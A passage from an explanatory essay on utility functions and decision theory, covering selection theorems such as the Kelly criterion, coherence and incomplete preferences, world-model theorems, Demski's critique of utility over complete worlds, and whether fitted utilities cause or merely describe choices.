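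The clearest example in his follow-up, *Some Existing Selection Theorems*, is the Kelly criterion for repeated, independent bets. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and bettors can stake any part of their wealth on heads at even odds. Someone who maximises expected wealth stakes everything each time, and has only a 0.6% chance of still having money after ten tosses. Someone who maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth stakes a fifth of it each time. If 60 of the next 100 tosses land heads, her $100 grows to about $750. No other strategy makes wealth grow faster in the long run, so after many bets, most of the money will probably belong to people who bet this way.

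This theorem predicts a particular utility function without assuming that anyone ought to have it. However, a bettor who follows the rule "stake a fifth" does equally well on this coin, even if she knows nothing about logarithms. Selection acts on what agents do, so it can favour a pattern of behaviour without favouring any particular mechanism that produces it.

Wentworth also includes coherence theorems, which he takes to show that any strategy no other strategy beats is equivalent to maximising expected utility. He acknowledges that these theorems typically assume something like money and an agent without internal states that affect its choices. Thornley and Petersen's work on incomplete preferences is a further objection. An agent can have gaps in its preferences and still avoid sure losses, so selection against sure losses alone would not remove the gaps.

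Markets are an example of selection leading to another type. Economists know that a market needn't behave like one trader with one utility function. Wentworth attributes this to internal states of the market that nobody can bet on, and suggests modelling markets as committees. A committee has several utility functions and chooses an option only if no alternative would be better for one member without being worse for another. Its preferences are therefore represented by a set of utility functions and can have gaps. He proved this only for a version without probabilities and conjectured the rest.

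Researchers have made more progress on what selection implies for an agent's beliefs. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that an agent that does well on average across suitable prediction tasks must contain information about how its environment works. In the basic task, the agent bets on whether an action will produce a certain result at most k times in n attempts, or more often. Suppose one bet has a 75% chance of winning and the other 25%. An agent that makes the worse bet with probability w wins with probability 0.75 − 0.5w, which is below the best possible 0.75 by a fraction 2w/3. If this shortfall is at most 10%, the agent makes the worse bet at most 15% of the time. We can then estimate the probability of the result from the agent's bets at different values of k.

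*General agents contain world models* (2025) contrasts this kind of result with representation theorems, which model agents that satisfy certain assumptions but don't prove that agents must satisfy them. However, Nayebi's theorems concern tasks whose goals are already specified. The theorems show what an agent must know to achieve those goals, but not whether it has a utility function, a set of utility functions or an incomplete preference relation.

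Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable language models answer more like utility maximisers. We would expect this trend if training selected for utility functions, but also if more capable models were merely better at giving consistent answers. Selection is so far the least well supported of the four explanations, although it is the only one from which we would learn something about the agents themselves.

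### The same symbol for different inputs

We can't always use two utility functions in the same way, even when they look the same on paper. Suppose going to a concert has a value of 2 for Mara. If this is the utility of an outcome, it already includes her being tired the next day, so adding the tiredness separately would count it twice. If it is the reward for a single step, the tiredness still has to be added, as part of the next step's reward. Wentworth lists other inputs to utility functions that theorists have used, including bet outcomes and whole trajectories, and suggests that people's goals concern things represented in their own models of the world.

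Demski (2020) argues in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* that the choice of input affects which preferences an agent can have. He criticises a view he calls reductive utility, which assumes that a rational agent's beliefs are about complete physical descriptions of the world, that its preferences assign a number to each description, and that a computer could calculate that number to any desired accuracy.

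These assumptions exclude some simple preferences. Suppose pressing a button on any day is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. We can write a world as a string with a 0 for each day without a press and a 1 for the day of the press. A program that evaluates the string 0000… has to produce an output after reading finitely many digits. If it outputs about −10 after reading a thousand zeros, it will output the same value for a world where the button is pressed on day 1,001, which should be worth 10. If it keeps reading until it finds a 1, it will never finish.

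Demski's alternative is to give values to events, as Jeffrey and Bolker do, without assuming that the events are made up of complete worlds. The agent needs only a probability that it will ever press the button. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/4 for pressing on the first day, 1/8 for the second and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never. The expected value is then 0. If the first day passes without a press, the probability of ever pressing falls to 1/3 and the expected value to about −3.3. After a second day without a press, they fall to 1/5 and −6. The agent can compute these values, and it will press the button at once because doing so is worth 10.

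A critical review posted with the essay describes a case where this fails. Suppose a computer picks a program at random, and somebody presses the button on day n if the program stops after exactly n steps. We can calculate the probability of any finite record of days. But the probability that somebody will ever press the button is the probability that a random program eventually stops, which no computer can calculate to arbitrary accuracy. Moving from worlds to events therefore helps only when the relevant probabilities are computable.

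The reviewer also doubts that we need preferences whose utilities can't be computed. But the reviewer agrees that defining preferences over physical descriptions is a real problem, because an agent would have to redefine its preferences whenever its theory of physics changed. Jeffrey and Bolker's framework offers at most part of a solution, since it doesn't specify how to describe the propositions or how to revise their desirabilities. The reviewer thinks infra-Bayesian physicalism can solve this problem while keeping a utility function.

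Demski later conceded that he had set up a false dichotomy for illustration. Someone can define utility on complete worlds without requiring it to be computable, and can value events whether or not they are made up of worlds. He still seems right on the more modest point that a theory of Mara's preferences needn't start with complete descriptions of the universe, since she can judge a night out without being able to assign a number to such a description.

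### Causes and summaries

Mentalists and behaviourists disagree about whether a utility function describes the cause of choices or only the choices, and the same dispute applies to these theorems. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* gives several ways to replace a person's probabilities with other numbers, and change the rule that combines them with utilities, without changing her preferences. Suppose Mara's confidence runs from 1 to 10, so that a 60% chance registers as 6.4. If she subtracts 1 and divides by 9 before weighing the outcomes, she will choose exactly as someone who uses ordinary probabilities would.

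That example could be just a change of units, but the paper also includes a version where a wavy curve relates the two scales. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that Savage's theorem doesn't rule out other descriptions that match a person's psychology better, but replies that expected utility is still the best explanation of such preferences. This reply is persuasive when the alternative is a contrived curve, but less so for the bettor who stakes a fifth of her wealth, because her simple rule is a better guess about what she is thinking than a logarithmic utility function.

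We can sometimes change the numbers to test whether they shape a machine's choices or only describe them. If a developer edits the scores in a reward model before using it to train a chatbot, the chatbot may learn to recommend dinner instead of the concert. Editing the utilities that a researcher has fitted to the finished chatbot's answers makes the fit worse but doesn't change its recommendations.
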